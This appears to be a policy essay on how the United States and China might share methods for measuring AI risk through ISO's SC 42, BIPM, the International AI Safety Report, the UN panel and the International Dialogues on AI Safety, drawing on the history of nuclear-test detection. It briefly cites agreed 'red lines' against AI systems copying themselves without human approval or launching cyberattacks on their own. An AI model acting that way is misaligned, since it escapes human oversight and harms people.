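The American government is hostile to international rules on AI. On 19 November 2026 President Trump told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported. The government's 2025 AI Action Plan tells officials to counter Chinese influence in international bodies, including those that set standards.

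The same government still takes part in technical work. CAISI belongs to the testing network, and NIST has had staff in BIPM's group on AI. An agreed way to calculate error bars would fit American policy fairly well because, unlike a worldwide limit on what models may do, it wouldn't stop a company from releasing anything. But a method can become a rule once a regulator cites it, as happened with atomic weights, so an American official who wants no rules has some reason to be wary of methods too.

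### Where the two countries meet

Several scientific and technical channels include people from both countries. Most of them assess evidence or make recommendations, and only ISO sets formal standards.

| Channel | What it does | Who chooses the members | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO's SC 42 | Sets methods and terms | National standards bodies | Published standards, such as those on vocabulary and risk management |
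| BIPM's task group on AI | Advises on measurement methods | The chair of BIPM's digital forum | Guidance planned, after a series of meetings |
| International AI Safety Report | Assesses evidence | Governments nominate the advisory panel, and an independent chair leads the writing | Full reports in January 2025 and February 2026 |
| UN scientific panel on AI | Assesses evidence | The General Assembly, from the Secretary-General's list | A summary report each year, the first due in July 2026 |
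| International Dialogues on AI Safety | Agrees on joint positions | The organisers invite scientists | Joint statements since 2023 |

SC 42, the joint AI committee of ISO and the IEC, has the clearest authority to write a standard that both countries would use. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) lists its weaknesses, including slow revision, limited expertise in advanced AI and fees to read most of its standards. The paper still describes ISO and the IEC as more promising than ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency. Critics have accused ITU of letting through poor or politically motivated proposals, and some large American companies have stopped taking part in it.

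Of these channels, a BIPM task group may be the best suited to measurement, though it is the least known. BIPM's *FORUM-MD Task Group on Building Safe and Trustworthy AI* lists the group's tasks as writing a common vocabulary that marks where metrologists and AI researchers use a word differently, assessing existing AI tests, and advising CIPM on traceability, uncertainty and bias. Its members come from national metrology institutes, and an earlier list in BIPM's *FORUM-MD ad hoc Task Group on Secure and Trustworthy AI* included both NIST and China's institute, NIM. The two already recognise each other's calibration certificates in other fields. But the group can only give guidance, and its terms of reference don't include a comparison in which several laboratories test the same model.

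The International AI Safety Report, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, summarises research on what advanced AI can do and how to manage its risks. Its advisory panel initially consisted of nominees from the 30 countries invited to Britain's 2023 AI summit and from the UN, the OECD and the EU. The UK government's *International scientific report on advanced AI safety expert advisory panel members* lists Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences as China's nominee. The report deliberately makes no policy recommendations, but the United States still declined to back the second edition, according to Time magazine.

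The UN panel had an even more political start. In February 2026 the General Assembly appointed its 40 members by 117 votes to two, with the United States and Paraguay against. The members serve as individuals and include both American and Chinese researchers, even though the US government opposed the appointments.

The report and the panel rely on evaluations published by others, so neither can make the results comparable. They could help by identifying where test results conflict and which details are missing. Both governments would find these findings harder to dismiss if they came from a group that included their own scientists.

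The International Dialogues on AI Safety go further in their recommendations but have no official standing. In Beijing in March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists agreed on "red lines" that no AI system should cross, including copying itself without human approval and carrying out serious cyberattacks on its own. They didn't specify a test for either, so two governments could sign the same list and still disagree about whether a model had crossed a line.

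### Three models for the safety institutes

*The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* compares three ways for government safety institutes to help set standards. The first would involve the signatories of the 2024 Seoul Declaration (the United States, nine allied or friendly countries, and the EU). The second would add China to that group, and the third would have the institutes advise their national delegations to SC 42.

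| Model | Speed of response | Legitimacy | Expertise | Example of a suitable standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul signatories | High | Low | High | Safety thresholds for advanced models |
| United States and China, perhaps with the other signatories | Medium | Medium | High | Plans for responding to incidents |
| SC 42 | Low | High | Low | Shared methods for interpreting models |

These ratings are the paper's judgements, made in 2024. It doesn't treat the models as competing options, and suggests that the allied group could write a standard first and then submit it to SC 42. China might understandably resist a text it could amend only at the end.

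The US-China model has the advantage that the two countries could deal with their own grievances in a small group. The paper predicts that they would meet behind closed doors, largely without industry, civil society or poorer countries. The hope is that others would adopt whatever the two largest AI powers agreed on. That is plausible for technical methods, but other countries might object to a limit on risk that they had no part in setting.

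The paper groups measurement standards with standards for product testing and performance, and assigns them all to the allied group because its members have similar values. That is a good argument for thresholds, since how much danger to accept is a matter of values, but a much weaker one for measurement. An American and a Chinese tester can disagree about whether a 5% success rate is too high and still calculate its uncertainty the same way. The group that includes China, or SC 42, could therefore set methods for statistics and reporting, while each government kept its own thresholds and secret questions.

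### Does shared measurement come before political agreement?

On one view, scientists can stay in contact when diplomats can't. China joined the Metre Convention in 1977, more than a year before the United States formally recognised its government. The best example may be the detection of nuclear tests. In 1976 a group of scientific experts from both sides of the Cold War began designing a system for exchanging earthquake data, which could reveal underground explosions. They ran large international trials in 1984 and 1991, so negotiators already had a tested method when talks on a treaty banning all nuclear tests began in 1994.

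The opposing view is that shared measurement follows politics. China joined the Metre Convention five years after President Nixon's visit, when relations were already improving. The seismologists met under a disarmament conference that governments had set up, and could not make those governments stop nuclear testing. The test-ban treaty still isn't in force, partly because neither the United States nor China has ratified it. Politics divided chemists too. The First World War split their committee on atomic weights, and the Cold War dispute over element names continued after the Soviet Union dissolved.

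The history fits a compromise between these views. Scientists made the political agreement easier to carry out, but they didn't create it. They also needed governments to tolerate their meetings long before anyone was ready to sign a treaty. The United States and China currently tolerate much such contact at ISO, at BIPM and among individual researchers.

A small trial would show how far that tolerance extends. At a June 2026 workshop on green computing, European and Chinese experts called differences in measurement methods their most urgent technical gap and preferred to run pilot projects before attempting mutual recognition, according to SESEC. For AI, NIST and NIM could each run the same harmless public test on the same open-weight model, with the same set-up, and send their results to a third institute before seeing each other's. If either government refused this trial, agreement on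 anything more sensitive would be very unlikely.

AI testers can't prepare as far ahead as the seismologists did. An earthquake recorded in 1984 looks much like one recorded in 1994, whereas a hacking test from two years ago may be too easy for every leading model. If the United States and China wanted an agreement in 2030, test questions they had agreed on in 2026 would be nearly useless, but they could still use the same reporting format, statistical methods and procedure for running a comparison.
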